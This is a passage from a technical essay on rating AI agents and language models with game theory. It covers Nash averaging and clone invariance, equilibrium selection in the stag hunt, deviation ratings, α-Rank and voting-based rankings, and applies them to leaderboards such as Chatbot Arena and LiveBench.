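Clone invariance lets an evaluator include every available agent or task without many similar entries skewing the result. Balduzzi and colleagues state the property as a theorem, but it can fail for agents outside the equilibrium team when there is more than one such team. Suppose rock, scissors and paper each beat the next with log-odds of 1, and a fourth agent, X, is even with all three. Any mixture of X with an equal blend of the other three is an equilibrium team, and maximum entropy gives each of the four a probability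 of 1/4. A weak agent that has log-odds of −1 against X and −3 against the others then gets a rating of −2.5. If someone adds a copy of X, maximum entropy gives each of the five a probability of 1/5, and the weak agent's rating rises to −2.2.

A tiny change in the match results can also make the ratings jump. In another of their examples, the first agent beats the second about 82% of the time, the second beats the third equally often, and the first and third are almost evenly matched. If the third has a tiny edge over the first, the agents form a cycle and all three get a rating of 0. If the first has the tiny edge instead, the equilibrium team consists of the first agent alone, and the second agent's rating drops to about −1.5. An evaluator with noisy match results couldn't tell these two cases apart.

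Balduzzi and colleagues also applied the idea to agents and tasks, using published scores for 20 agents on 54 Atari games. One player picked agents and the other picked the games on which they did worst. The human baseline tied for first place with the best programs, although programs had appeared to surpass people on average. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the standard collection contained too many games that suited the programs. They used an ordinary equilibrium solver rather than the maximum-entropy rule, but the tie would hold under either. Equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game are interchangeable, so any agent that belongs to one equilibrium earns the full value against every equilibrium mix of Atari games. A different choice of equilibrium could have changed only the scores of lower-ranked agents.

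They acknowledged that the method takes an adversarial view of evaluation and "removes control from the user", who may have good reasons to weight the tasks differently.

### Why the rule does not carry over

Outside two-player zero-sum games, a mixture of two equilibria may not be an equilibrium. For example, if both players in Bach or Stravinsky toss separate coins to choose between the two concerts, Row does better by always going to Bach. Entropy can then have several peaks among the equilibria, and an evaluator may have to compare equilibria that nobody knows how to list. Marris and colleagues therefore recommend coarse correlated equilibria, since any mixture of these is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. They mention entropy and the players' total payoff among the possible criteria for choosing one, though total payoff doesn't always identify a single equilibrium.

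Maximum entropy also no longer protects against clones. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) show this in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* with another version of Chicken, whose actions are "swerve" and "straight". If both drivers swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, each gets −12. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 11/12, and both actions earn −1/12. This equilibrium has the highest entropy of the game's three because the other two involve no randomness.

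Listing "straight" twice for each driver changes the rule's result, even though the drivers' real options stay the same. In the equilibria where one driver swerves and the other goes straight, the second driver can choose between the two copies at random, which raises the total entropy from 0 to 0.693. The mixed equilibrium gains less from the copies and reaches only 0.689, so the rule no longer selects it. The other two equilibria tie, so the rule no longer picks a single one. In either of them, the driver who swerves gets a score of −1 for "swerve" and −12 for "straight", whereas the two actions scored the same in the mixed equilibrium.

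Even without clones, the rule can select an unhelpful equilibrium. In the three-agent game with rival conventions, it selects the symmetric mixed equilibrium. All three agents tie there, and learning agents don't stay at it.

### Solvers that choose without telling anyone

A program that computes an equilibrium has to stop at a particular one, so an evaluator may be using a selection rule without having chosen it. In *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, Leal (2026) tested whether standard solvers stop at different equilibria of the same two-player zero-sum game. The single-author preprint, from June 2026, covers six small games whose equilibria are all known exactly.

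The main comparison is between two kinds of solver. CFR+, a standard method in poker research, tracks how much better each action would have done and returns an average of all the strategies it has tried. Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), the method behind the Stratego program DeepNash, pulls the players towards a reference strategy during learning, updates that reference periodically, and returns the final strategy. Both solvers picked the maximum-entropy equilibrium in the three games whose equilibrium sets are symmetric, but they picked different equilibria from each other in the other three.

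One of those three was Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and one round of betting. The first player can bluff by betting with the lowest card, and any bluffing rate from zero to one third can be part of an equilibrium. R-NaD reached a rate of 0.180, close to the maximum-entropy rate of 0.201, while CFR+ reached 0.068. An evaluator who used R-NaD's strategy as the reference opponent would therefore test agents against more than twice as much bluffing as one who used CFR+'s.

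Leal repeated the comparison on 180 random games, each with some "safe" actions that earn the value of the game whatever the opponent does. Both solvers converged in 162 of them. R-NaD found the maximum-entropy equilibrium in all 162, while CFR+ found a less even equilibrium in 94%. The solvers use no random numbers, so the difference wasn't due to chance. Too little computing time wasn't the cause either, since in one of the original games, running CFR+ for 100 times as many iterations moved its result further from the maximum-entropy equilibrium.

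Which equilibrium R-NaD finds depends partly on its initial reference. This is usually uniform play, which gives every action the same probability. When Leal biased the initial reference in Kuhn poker, the bluffing rate ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, and every result was still an exact equilibrium. Leal conjectures that R-NaD finds the equilibrium closest to its initial reference, but hasn't proved it.

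The choice of equilibrium makes no difference against a perfect opponent, because every equilibrium strategy secures the game's value. Leal also tested the strategies against opponents who folded or called too often. In Kuhn poker, R-NaD's strategy did at least as well as CFR+'s against all 25 opponents tested, but the largest gap was only 0.018. In the other games the largest gaps were below 0.008, and neither solver's strategy was always better. The Kuhn gap is about a third of the game's value to the second player (1/18), but much smaller than the differences that equilibrium selection can cause in general-sum games. Leal's evidence on games with several moves comes from Kuhn poker alone, so larger games could behave differently.

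### The best equilibrium or the safest?

In general-sum games, an evaluator might choose the equilibrium that gives the players the highest payoffs. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten studied this idea in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), along with a rival idea based on safety. The usual illustration is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate, but either can catch a hare alone.

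| | Column: Stag | Column: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row: Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The hunters are in equilibrium if both hunt stag or if both hunt hare. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning every player does at least as well there as in any other equilibrium and someone does better. If the hunters could talk and trusted each other, they would both prefer to hunt stag.

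The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant, which roughly means that it is the safer choice for a player who is unsure what the other will do. To find the risk-dominant equilibrium, we multiply the amounts that each player would lose by being the only one to switch, and pick the equilibrium with the larger product. A hunter who switches from Stag to Hare while the other stays with Stag loses 4 − 3 = 1, so the product for the stag equilibrium is 1 × 1 = 1. A hunter who switches from Hare to Stag while the other stays with Hare loses 3 − 0 = 3, so the product for the hare equilibrium is 3 × 3 = 9. A hunter who thinks the other will choose Stag with probability $p$ expects $4p$ from Stag and 3 from Hare, so Stag is the better choice only if $p$ is above 3/4. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do and assumes even odds would expect 2 from Stag and choose Hare.

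The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each hunter chooses Stag with probability 3/4. Maximum entropy selects this one, so three reasonable-sounding rules select three different equilibria.

| Rule | Equilibrium it selects | Score of "always Stag" | Score of "always Hare" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance | Both choose Stag | 4 | 3 |
| Risk dominance | Both choose Hare | 0 | 3 |
| Maximum entropy | Each chooses Stag with probability 3/4 | 3 | 3 |

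Harsanyi and Selten thought that payoff dominance should take priority in a case like this, but Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995 and made risk dominance the criterion. Payoff dominance also often fails to select an equilibrium. In Bach or Stravinsky, each player prefers a different equilibrium, so neither is best for both.

### Following a path from random play

The limiting logit equilibrium is a more general rule, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995. It starts with players who choose at random and gradually makes them more sensitive to their payoffs. At each stage, player $i$ uses strategy $s$ with probability

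$$x_i(s)=\frac{e^{u_i(s,x_{-i})/\tau}}{\sum_{s'}e^{u_i(s',x_{-i})/\tau}}.$$

Better strategies are more likely, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how much more likely. When $\tau$ is very high, payoffs hardly matter, so every strategy has nearly the same probability. When $\tau$ is close to 0, the players almost always choose a best response. The evaluator starts at a high temperature and finds probabilities that satisfy the formula for all players at once, so that each player responds to what the others actually do. The evaluator then lowers $\tau$ slightly, finds the nearby solution, and repeats until $\tau$ approaches 0. This path leads to a Nash equilibrium, and it selects only one except in rare games whose payoffs line up exactly.

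In the stag hunt, the path leads to the hare equilibrium:

| Temperature $\tau$ | Probability of Stag |
|---|---|
| Infinite | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 1 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% |

At first each hunter chooses Stag half the time, so Hare earns more. As the hunters become more sensitive to payoffs, both shift towards Hare, which makes Stag even less attractive. Below a temperature of about 0.28, the formula also has solutions close to the stag equilibrium, but the path never reaches them because it is already near Hare.

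The path leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium here, but it doesn't have to in larger games. In the three-agent game, A risk-dominates B if we compare only those two, but the path from uniform play ends with everyone using B, just as learning from the same starting point did.

The formula for the players' randomness also matters. *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games* (Dong and Zhang, 2026) studies a similar path that also starts from uniform play. Players maximise a weighted sum of their expected payoff and the logarithms of their choice probabilities, and the weight on payoffs gradually grows. In these games, two or more players earn something only if they all choose the same convention. For two players, Dong and Zhang prove that the path leads to the convention with the largest $\sqrt{a_1}+\sqrt{a_2}$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the players' payoffs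 from that convention, if there is no tie for the largest sum.

This can differ from both the highest total payoff and risk dominance, which in these games favours the convention with the highest product of payoffs. Suppose three conventions have the following payoffs.

| Convention | Payoffs | Total | Product | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 81, 1 | 82 | 81 | 10 |
| Second | 25, 25 | 50 | 625 | 10 |
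| Third | 64, 9 | 73 | 576 | 11 |

Each measure selects a different convention. The square-root rule also depends on the units used for each player's payoffs. Multiplying all of player 2's payoffs by 4 doesn't affect anyone's incentives, but it raises the square-root sums to 11, 15 and 14, so the path leads to the second convention instead of the third. An evaluator's choice of path could therefore change which agent comes first. With three or more players, the square-root rule can fail.

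### Rating language models with three players

Liu and colleagues used the limiting logit equilibrium to rate language models. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena ask users to submit prompts and compare two models' answers, then convert the results into Elo ratings. Those ratings measure average performance over the prompts, so they depend on which prompts people submit. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly added whichever new model got the top rating. Under Elo, the models increasingly specialised in the skill that the prompts tested most often, whereas under equilibrium ratings they continued to improve across different skills.

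Their method treats evaluation as a game with three players. One chooses a prompt, the "king" chooses a model, and the "rebel" chooses a model to challenge it. A judge compares the two answers, and the king receives a payoff between −1 for a clear loss and 1 for a clear win. The rebel receives the opposite amount, or −1 if it picks the same model as the king, which discourages copying. The prompt player receives the size of the king's win or loss, so it looks for prompts that separate the two models. The game is general-sum because the prompt player's payoff doesn't depend on which model wins. A model's rating is what the king would gain by switching to it at the chosen equilibrium, so the best models get 0 and the others get negative ratings.

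They ran the game with 17 language models and 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a public collection chosen to tell strong models apart. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged every pair of models eight times on each prompt, four times in each order, for a total of 544,000 judgements.

The researchers had to change the logit path's starting point before they could follow it. The path usually starts from the distribution with the highest Shannon entropy, the measure that Nash averaging uses, and adding clones shifts that distribution. In the stag hunt, suppose both players' lists contain four identical Stag agents and one Hare agent. A player who picks uniformly from the list chooses Stag 80% of the time, so Stag earns 3.2 on average and Hare earns 3. The path now leads to the stag equilibrium, and the three extra copies of Stag have raised the score of "always Stag" from 0 to 4.

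Liu and colleagues prevent this with affinity entropy, which takes account of how similar the strategies are. They measure the average squared difference between two strategies' payoffs and convert it to a similarity between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the strategies are clones. In the version they used, if every pair of strategies is either identical or completely dissimilar, the formula simplifies to

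$$H_a(x)=1-\sum_c X_c^2,$$

where $X_c$ is the total probability of all the strategies in clone group $c$. This is the chance that two random draws come from different groups. It is highest when every group has the same total probability, however that probability is divided within the group. With four Stag agents and one Hare agent, the path therefore starts at 50% Stag again and ends at the hare equilibrium.

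To test the method, they added up to 500 redundant prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Its Elo rank had fallen sharply after 250. Under the equilibrium ratings it stayed in first place, and the other models also kept their ranks. When they replaced affinity entropy with Shannon entropy, the equilibrium rankings changed, so having a unique equilibrium wasn't enough to keep the rankings stable. They also tried nearly identical prompts, with small random changes to the payoffs. The method no longer guarantees invariance in that case, but its rankings changed much less than the Elo rankings did.

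One problem with the result is that Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the contest it won. Liu and colleagues warn that the judge may favour its own answers and that nobody should treat the rankings as an objective assessment. Clone invariance doesn't correct this, because the bias is in the payoffs, not in the number of prompts.

They found 80 equilibria in which nobody randomises. The king uses Gemini 1.5 Pro in 32 of these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in another 32, and Gemini 1.5 Flash in the remaining 16. Such equilibria can arise when one model clearly beats all 16 others on some prompt. The prompt player and the king then get their highest possible payoff, and the rebel loses whichever model it picks. An evaluator free to choose any equilibrium could therefore rank any of these three models first or joint first.

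In an appendix, they compared their chosen equilibrium with 127 others in which players randomise. They first asked how each player would do if it followed its part of one equilibrium while the others picked their parts at random from all 128. Many of the equilibria did badly because they relied on everyone coordinating. They then let the players gradually adjust their beliefs, giving more weight to equilibria that had earned more. After 10,000 rounds, the three players' total expected payoff was highest under the chosen equilibrium, which the paper describes as risk-dominant among the 128.

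This is decent evidence that the equilibrium isn't fragile, but the other 127 came from a search for equilibria whose ratings differed as much as possible, so they may include more extreme cases than a typical sample would. The total payoff is also an odd measure for this game. The king's and rebel's payoffs cancel out whenever the two players use different models, so the total mostly reflects how well the prompts separate the models.

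They also point out that, without the extra prompts, their rankings were close to the Elo rankings, with a few models moving by one or two places. This is reassuring about how the method behaves on ordinary data, but it can't be the main reason to trust a method meant to correct Elo.

### Is the rule a value judgement or a prediction?

An evaluator who chooses an equilibrium by rule may be predicting how co-players will behave or judging which behaviour should set the standard, and these need different defences. We can test a prediction that hunters will choose Hare by watching hunters. That won't tell us whether an evaluator is right to score agents at the stag equilibrium because they should be ready to cooperate. If the equilibrium is chosen for that reason, the score of 4 for "always Stag" no longer estimates what the agent will earn.

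The rules have some support as predictions. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which the limiting logit equilibrium approximated how people play. In 1993, Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, showed that a population of players who choose best responses but occasionally make mistakes spends nearly all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium when mistakes are very rare. But the result depends on how the players learn. Robson and Vega-Redondo found in 1996 that players who imitate successful players can end up at the payoff-dominant equilibrium instead.

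These details don't matter when one equilibrium gives players a higher payoff if they coordinate and also protects them better if they don't. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) reports that large populations settle on such an equilibrium in the long run, whether the players seek or avoid risk, under both learning rules it studies. The stag hunt has no such equilibrium, because Stag has the higher payoff and Hare is safer.

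The equilibrium of Liu and colleagues' three-player game can't be defended as a prediction as it stands, because nobody plays the game. Nobody acts as the king, who picks a model, or the rebel, who picks a challenger, so there is no behaviour to compare with the equilibrium. Model developers and benchmark designers arguably play something similar, since developers want to beat their rivals and designers want prompts that separate the leading models. The equilibrium would then be a prediction about the industry, but Liu and colleagues tested that prediction only in a simulation with invented skills. For now, the ratings seem easier to defend as a value judgement that prompts which separate strong models should count most, and that repeating a prompt shouldn't make it count more.

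People can reasonably disagree with that judgement. If thousands of users submit nearly the same request, the repetition may be spam, or it may show what people want from a language model. In the second case, an evaluator who removes its effect discards useful information. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring repeated votes goes against the spirit of voting theory, which some other rating methods use, but they argue that open leaderboards need protection from redundant prompts as well as redundant models.

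Maximum entropy requires judgement, even though it seems to assume as little as possible, because a uniform distribution depends on which strategies someone chose to list. Affinity entropy groups strategies that earn the same payoffs, so adding exact copies doesn't change the result. The evaluator still has to decide how similar two strategies must be to count as one. Liu and colleagues set this threshold so strictly that only almost exact copies qualify.

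For agents that will meet real co-players, such as negotiators or self-driving cars, the natural defence of a rule is that it predicts how those co-players will behave. But an evaluator with enough data to confirm the prediction could skip the rule and score the agent against the co-players' observed behaviour. The rule is most useful before such data exist, for example when the co-players are unreleased systems, but that is also when it is hardest to check.

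A value judgement is easier to defend when the evaluator can help bring the equilibrium about. A regulator who requires cars to drive on the left can reasonably score driving agents at that equilibrium, because the law gives every driver a reason to keep left. An evaluator without that authority can report the scores under several rules, or use a method such as deviation ratings that doesn't select an equilibrium. In the stag hunt, "always Hare" scores 3 under all three rules, but "always Stag" scores 4, 0 or 3 depending on the rule. An evaluator who reports only one of these numbers for "always Stag" should say which rule produced it and why they chose that rule.

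## Can an agent be rated without choosing an equilibrium?

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu et al., 2025) proposed a score that needs no rule for picking an equilibrium. It works for any number of players with any mix of interests, and adding copies of an agent cannot change it. Other researchers have replaced equilibrium with a model of evolution or a vote.

### How deviation ratings work

Deviation ratings use coarse correlated equilibria, in which a device such as a public coin picks a combination of strategies and no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed strategy instead. An agent's rating is the amount a player would gain by ignoring the device and committing to that agent:

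$$r_i(s_i')=\sum_s P(s)\left[u_i(s_i',s_{-i})-u_i(s)\right].$$

In equilibrium no such gain is positive, so the best possible rating is 0. Most games have many of these equilibria, with different gains, so the method settles the ratings in rounds:

1. Find the distribution $P$ that makes the largest gain, over all players and agents, as small as possible.
2. Some agents' gains cannot go any lower without pushing another gain above that level. Fix the ratings of these agents.
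3. Keep the fixed ratings where they are, make the largest remaining gain as small as possible, and repeat until every agent has a rating.

Every gain is linear in $P$, so each round is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Each round fixes at least one rating, so there are never more rounds than strategies.

The ratings are unique even when the game has multiple equilibria. The evaluator takes them from the minimum values of linear programs, and each program has only one minimum value, though many distributions may reach it.

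In the stag hunt, the method ends with a device that sends both hunters after the stag with probability 3/4 and after hares otherwise. Hunters who follow it average 3.75. A hunter who commits to either Stag or Hare averages 3, so both strategies get a rating of 3 − 3.75 = −0.75.

### The three agents again

The game with rival conventions A and B and the adaptable agent C takes two rounds. The table shows what a player gains by committing to each agent, depending on what the device would have picked.

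| Device picks | Commit to A | Commit to B | Commit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for both players | 0 | −4 | −1 |
| B for both players | −3 | 0 | −1 |

In round one, the gain from committing to C is −1 whether the device picks A-A or B-B. The other combinations give a higher gain, averaged over the two players: −0.5 for B with C, 0 for A with C or C with C, and 2.5 for A with B. No distribution can therefore bring C's gain below −1 for both players, and only mixtures of A-A and B-B reach −1. If the probability of A-A is between 1/4 and 2/3, the gains of A and B are also at most −1, so the method sets C's rating at −1.

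In round two, let $p$ be the probability of A-A. A's gain is $-3(1-p)$ and B's is $-4p$. Changing $p$ to lower one gain raises the other, so the larger gain is smallest when the two are equal, at $p=3/7$. A and B both get a rating of −12/7, or about −1.71. The average payoffs confirm this rating. Players who follow the device average $\tfrac37\cdot4+\tfrac47\cdot3=\tfrac{24}{7}$, while a player who commits to A or B averages 12/7, which is 12/7 less. A player who commits to C averages 17/7.

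C ranks first, although the device never picks it, because it is the safest commitment for a player who doesn't know which convention applies. C earns 3 if everyone else uses A and 2 if everyone else uses B, in each case 1 less than the player would earn by matching them. Committing to A earns 3 less than matching if the others use B, and committing to B earns 4 less if they use A.

Whether that safety is worth having depends on the co-players. If they use only A and B, C is the best choice when the share using A is between 1/4 and 2/3. Above that range A is better, and below it B is better. The 3/7 in the calculation is the probability that makes A and B equally bad, not an estimate of this share. An evaluator who knows that most agents on the market follow A therefore shouldn't recommend C because of its rating.

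The rating also doesn't depend on how well C does with a copy of itself. Suppose two copies of C earned 10 each instead of 1. All-C would then be by far the best equilibrium, but the three ratings would not change. When the device always picks C, committing to C changes nothing, so C's gain is 0, and the method instead selects a distribution that lowers it to −1. Marris and colleagues defend choosing the strictest equilibrium, the one that players lose most by leaving, partly by arguing that strict equilibria tend to pay more. In this example, though, the selected equilibrium pays far less than all-C. The evaluator doesn't have to pick an equilibrium, but the method still ranks some equilibria above others.

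### What copies and blends can change

C has the highest plain average of the three agents. Adding two copies of A to the pool raises A's average from 1.67 to 2.6 and C's from 2 to 2.4, so A overtakes C. The deviation ratings stay the same, because the copies give the device more ways to divide A's 3/7 share among identical agents but don't change what anyone gains by committing.

Marris and colleagues prove the same for blends. An agent that plays A half the time and C half the time gets the average of their ratings, and adding it leaves the other ratings unchanged. In one demonstration, they drew random blends for a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose if they match. When most of the blends were close to paper, the plain average ranked scissors first, but the deviation ratings were the same for every blend.

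They also prove that the ratings exist for every finite game and are never positive. An agent that does at least as well as another against every combination of co-players never gets a lower rating. Adding a bonus that depends only on the co-players' actions doesn't change the ratings, since a player gets it regardless of its own choice.

They describe Nash averaging as the special case of deviation rating for two-player zero-sum games, apart from a constant. This holds for agents that belong to an equilibrium team, but the two methods can differ for weaker agents. For example, copying agent X, which was even with rock, scissors and paper, raised a weak agent's rating under Nash averaging. The weak agent's deviation rating is −3 with or without the copy, because deviation rating uses the equilibrium that is worst for the weak agent, and that equilibrium leaves X out.

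### Language models and Atari programs

Marris and colleagues applied the method to August 2024 data from LiveBench, a benchmark that scores language models on 18 tasks. Their three-player game is similar to Liu and colleagues', with tasks in place of prompts. The first model player gets the difference between the two models' scores on the task, the second gets the negative of that difference, and the task player gets its absolute value.

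Elo and the plain average gave nearly identical ratings. Under the deviation ratings, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first place. To explain the tie, the researchers divided each rating into contributions from individual tasks. Claude stood out at generating code, Gemini at summarising, GPT-4o at a word-grouping puzzle, and Llama at other tasks. They consider it more honest to group such models than to rank them, because ranking them requires judging which tasks matter more. But the tie is little help to a buyer who only needs code and so already knows which tasks matter.

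They also rated 20 entries on Atari games. The plain average put human players 18th, ahead of only an early program called DQN and random play. In a three-player game like the one for LiveBench, humans rose to 7th, because they do relatively well on some games that are hard for the programs.

A further experiment tested whether the ratings help developers improve their agents. The researchers started with eight random strategies per player, then repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. They measured progress by how much players could still gain by deviating to any strategy in the full game. In a three-player version of Kuhn poker, which is zero-sum, selecting by either deviation ratings or average payoffs reduced this possible gain. In Sheriff, a general-sum negotiation game, only selecting by deviation ratings did. Two small games are weak evidence for how the method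 would guide the development of large models.

### Payoff ratings

In 2022, Marris and colleagues had already used coarse correlated equilibria in their payoff ratings, which score an agent by its expected payoff when it is drawn from the equilibrium distribution. An agent that is never drawn has no score, so they allow the largest gain from deviating to be slightly above its minimum and choose the distribution with the highest entropy within that limit. This gives every combination of agents at least a tiny probability.

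In the three-agent game, their device picks A-A and B-B about half the time each, so A scores 4 and B scores 3. It rarely picks C, and when it does, it almost always pairs C with B, which earns C 2. The payoff ratings therefore rank A first and C last, whereas the deviation ratings rank C first. A payoff rating measures how well an agent does when everyone coordinates around it, while a deviation rating measures how well it does when a player chooses it without coordinating.

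Payoff ratings also tend to give equal scores to agents that beat each other in a cycle. Suppose rock always beats scissors, paper beats rock 80% of the time, and scissors beats paper 70% of the time. If a match between two copies of the same agent counts as even, the average win rates against all three are 0.567 for rock, 0.533 for paper and 0.4 for scissors. The payoff rating is 0.5 for all three, because an opponent who expected rock would use paper more often.

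The researchers found a similar cycle in the 2018/19 Premier League season. Chelsea beat Crystal Palace, Crystal Palace beat Leicester, and Leicester beat Chelsea. Manchester City, which could beat the otherwise dominant Liverpool, only drew with those three. The equilibrium used Manchester City and all three clubs in the cycle, so Leicester and Crystal Palace got the same rating as Manchester City despite finishing in the middle of the table. That would make sense if opponents could choose which club to field. In a league, every club plays every other club equally often, so the plain average describes the contest better.

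### Rating agents by evolution

Learning agents often cycle instead of settling at a Nash equilibrium, so *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) rates agents by how often an evolutionary process visits them. Each player role has its own population, whose members normally all use the same agent. Occasionally, one member tries a different agent. Others may copy it, and the new agent either takes over the population or dies out before anyone tries another.

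If the newcomer earns $u$ more than the agent it would replace, it takes over with probability

$$\rho(u)=\frac{1-e^{-\alpha u}}{1-e^{-m\alpha u}},$$

where $m$ is the population size and $\alpha$, the ranking intensity, controls how strongly payoffs affect copying. If the two agents earn the same, the probability is $1/m$. With $m=50$ and $\alpha=0.1$, a newcomer that earns 1 more takes over 9.6% of the time, an equally good one 2% of the time, and one that earns 1 less only 0.07% of the time.

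Even a worse newcomer sometimes succeeds, so the process can reach every combination of agents from every other. In the long run, it therefore spends a fixed share of its time at each combination, wherever it starts, and α-Rank orders combinations by these shares. In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy gets a third of the time. In Bach or Stravinsky, both players attend Bach half the time and Stravinsky the other half. The calculation takes polynomial time in the number of combinations. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* applied the method in 2025.

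The shares can depend heavily on $\alpha$. For the three-agent game with populations of 50, solving the equations gives these shares of a player's time:

| Ranking intensity $\alpha$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.001 | 33.2% | 33.2% | 33.6% |
| 0.01 | 32.5% | 35.5% | 32.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 98.5% | 0.7% |

C leads at first because weak selection favors a high unweighted average payoff. B then overtakes it because all-A is easier to leave than all-B. Starting from all-A, one population can switch to C and lower its payoff by 1. The other population then does better by switching to B, and the first follows it to B. Starting from all-B, a switch to C also lowers the payoff by 1, but the other population gains nothing by switching from B. Reaching all-A this way therefore takes a second step that lowers a population's payoff.

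Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend a large $\alpha$ and advise evaluators to try a range of values. As $\alpha$ approaches infinity, worse newcomers never succeed, so the process stays in whichever convention it reaches first and the ranking is no longer unique. The appropriate range also depends on the payoff units, since multiplying every payoff by 10 has the same effect as multiplying $\alpha$ by 10. Adding copies of an agent can also change the shares, because they give a population more ways to switch to that agent.

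### How many games does an accurate ranking need?

Evaluators usually estimate payoffs from noisy simulations. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, worked out how many are enough for α-Rank. With infinite $\alpha$, the method only needs to know which of two agents earns more against each combination of co-players. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest such difference in the table, $M$ the largest possible size of a payoff, $K$ the number of players and $|S|$ the number of combinations. All the comparisons are correct with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the evaluator simulates each combination more than

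$$\frac{8M^2}{\Delta^2}\ln\frac{2|S|K}{\delta}$$

times. A game with two players, nine combinations, payoffs up to 4 and a smallest difference of 1 would need about 840 simulations per combination for 95% confidence. If the smallest difference were 0.1, the number would rise to about 84,000. The three-agent game has no such number, because A and C earn exactly the same against C, and no finite amount of noisy data can establish an exact tie.

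Their guarantee for finite $\alpha$ covers ties but requires far too many simulations to be practical. For nine combinations, one factor in the formula already exceeds $10^{19}$. The ranking may need fewer simulations, but the proof doesn't show that.

The evaluator doesn't usually know the smallest difference in advance, so Rowland and colleagues designed a procedure, ResponseGraphUCB, that maintains a confidence interval for each payoff and keeps simulating a pair until their intervals no longer overlap. Easy comparisons therefore need fewer simulations. If the budget runs out first, the researchers show how to convert the remaining uncertainty about payoffs into a range for each agent's ranking weight. The weights of ten simulated football agents were sensitive to uncertainty in the payoffs, which illustrates why such ranges are needed.

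### Letting each task vote

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* objects to adversarial task selection, in which an adversary chooses the tasks. If one task out of a hundred is the hardest for every agent, the adversary puts all its weight there, and the other 99 no longer affect the scores. The task player in the LiveBench game instead looks for tasks that separate models, but it can also concentrate on a few tasks, and the user still doesn't control the weights.

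The paper's alternative treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents. The evaluator needs no common scale for a racing time and a translation score, and can give important tasks more votes. The voting rule determines which guarantees the result has:

- **Condorcet consistency:** an agent that beats every other agent in head-to-head majority votes comes first.
- **Population consistency:** if two separate sets of tasks agree on a winner, combining them doesn't change it.
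- **Clone consistency:** adding near-copies of an agent doesn't change the ranking of the others.

No deterministic rule can satisfy the first two together. The paper favours maximal lotteries, which satisfy all three by choosing probabilities instead of a single winner. Let $M_{xy}$ be the number of voters who prefer agent $x$ to agent $y$ minus the number who prefer $y$ to $x$. A maximal lottery is a distribution $p$ over agents with $p^{\top}Mq\ge0$ for every distribution $q$, so no other lottery beats it. Such a lottery is an equilibrium strategy of the zero-sum game with payoff matrix $M$. A full ranking is built by removing the agents with positive probability and repeating the calculation on the rest.

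In the three-agent game, we can let each possible partner vote according to how well the agents do with it.

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Partner A | A, then C, then B |
| Partner B | B, then C, then A |
| Partner C | B first, A and C tied |

B beats both A and C by two votes to one, so the maximal lottery picks B with certainty. But C has a higher plain average than B, because it earns 3 more with partner A and only 1 less with each of the other two partners. Voting counts each difference equally, whatever its size, so it leaves out information that matters to an evaluator who cares about total payoff.

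Copying voters can also change the winner. Two more copies of partner A would give A majorities of 3–2 over B and 3–1 over C, so A would win. The paper presents this as an advantage, because a method that ignores copied tasks gives users no way to give some tasks more weight. But when copies count, the evaluator has to check whether, say, five similar tasks reflect real demand or a poorly assembled benchmark.

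### Equilibria from rankings, and ratings for each context

*Nash without Numbers* (Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues, 2026) also uses votes, in this case to define an equilibrium. Each player ranks its own strategies for every combination of the co-players' strategies, instead of assigning them payoffs. When the co-players randomise, each ranking counts as a vote, weighted by how often that combination occurs. A best response is any mix of the strategies that win under the chosen voting rule.

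Suppose the three-agent game uses the Borda count, which gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for last, with tied agents sharing the points. All-A and all-B are still equilibria, because a player who faces a fixed partner needs only a ranking to find its best response. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, players now use A and B half the time each and never use C, whereas with payoffs they used A, B and C with probabilities 1/4, 1/8 and 5/8. Ordinal data therefore avoid the need for exact payoffs, but the evaluator still has to choose between conventions.

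Gemp and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists if the set of winners doesn't change too abruptly as the votes shift. Borda and maximal lotteries meet this condition, and adding a little random noise to the votes makes other rules meet it too. The equilibrium can be hard to compute, because even a zero-sum game may stop being zero-sum once the Borda count replaces its payoffs.

A preprint from September 2026 questions whether there should be a single rating at all. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, rate agents separately for each context, such as a prompt, a language or a group of users. For context $x$, they calculate

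$$A_{jk}(x)=\Pr(j\text{ preferred to }k\mid x)-\Pr(k\text{ preferred to }j\mid x)$$

and treat the results as the payoffs of a zero-sum game between two players who each choose a distribution over agents. Every agent with positive probability in equilibrium counts as a winner for that context. One model can therefore win on code and another on poetry, without the mix of prompts deciding which comes first overall.

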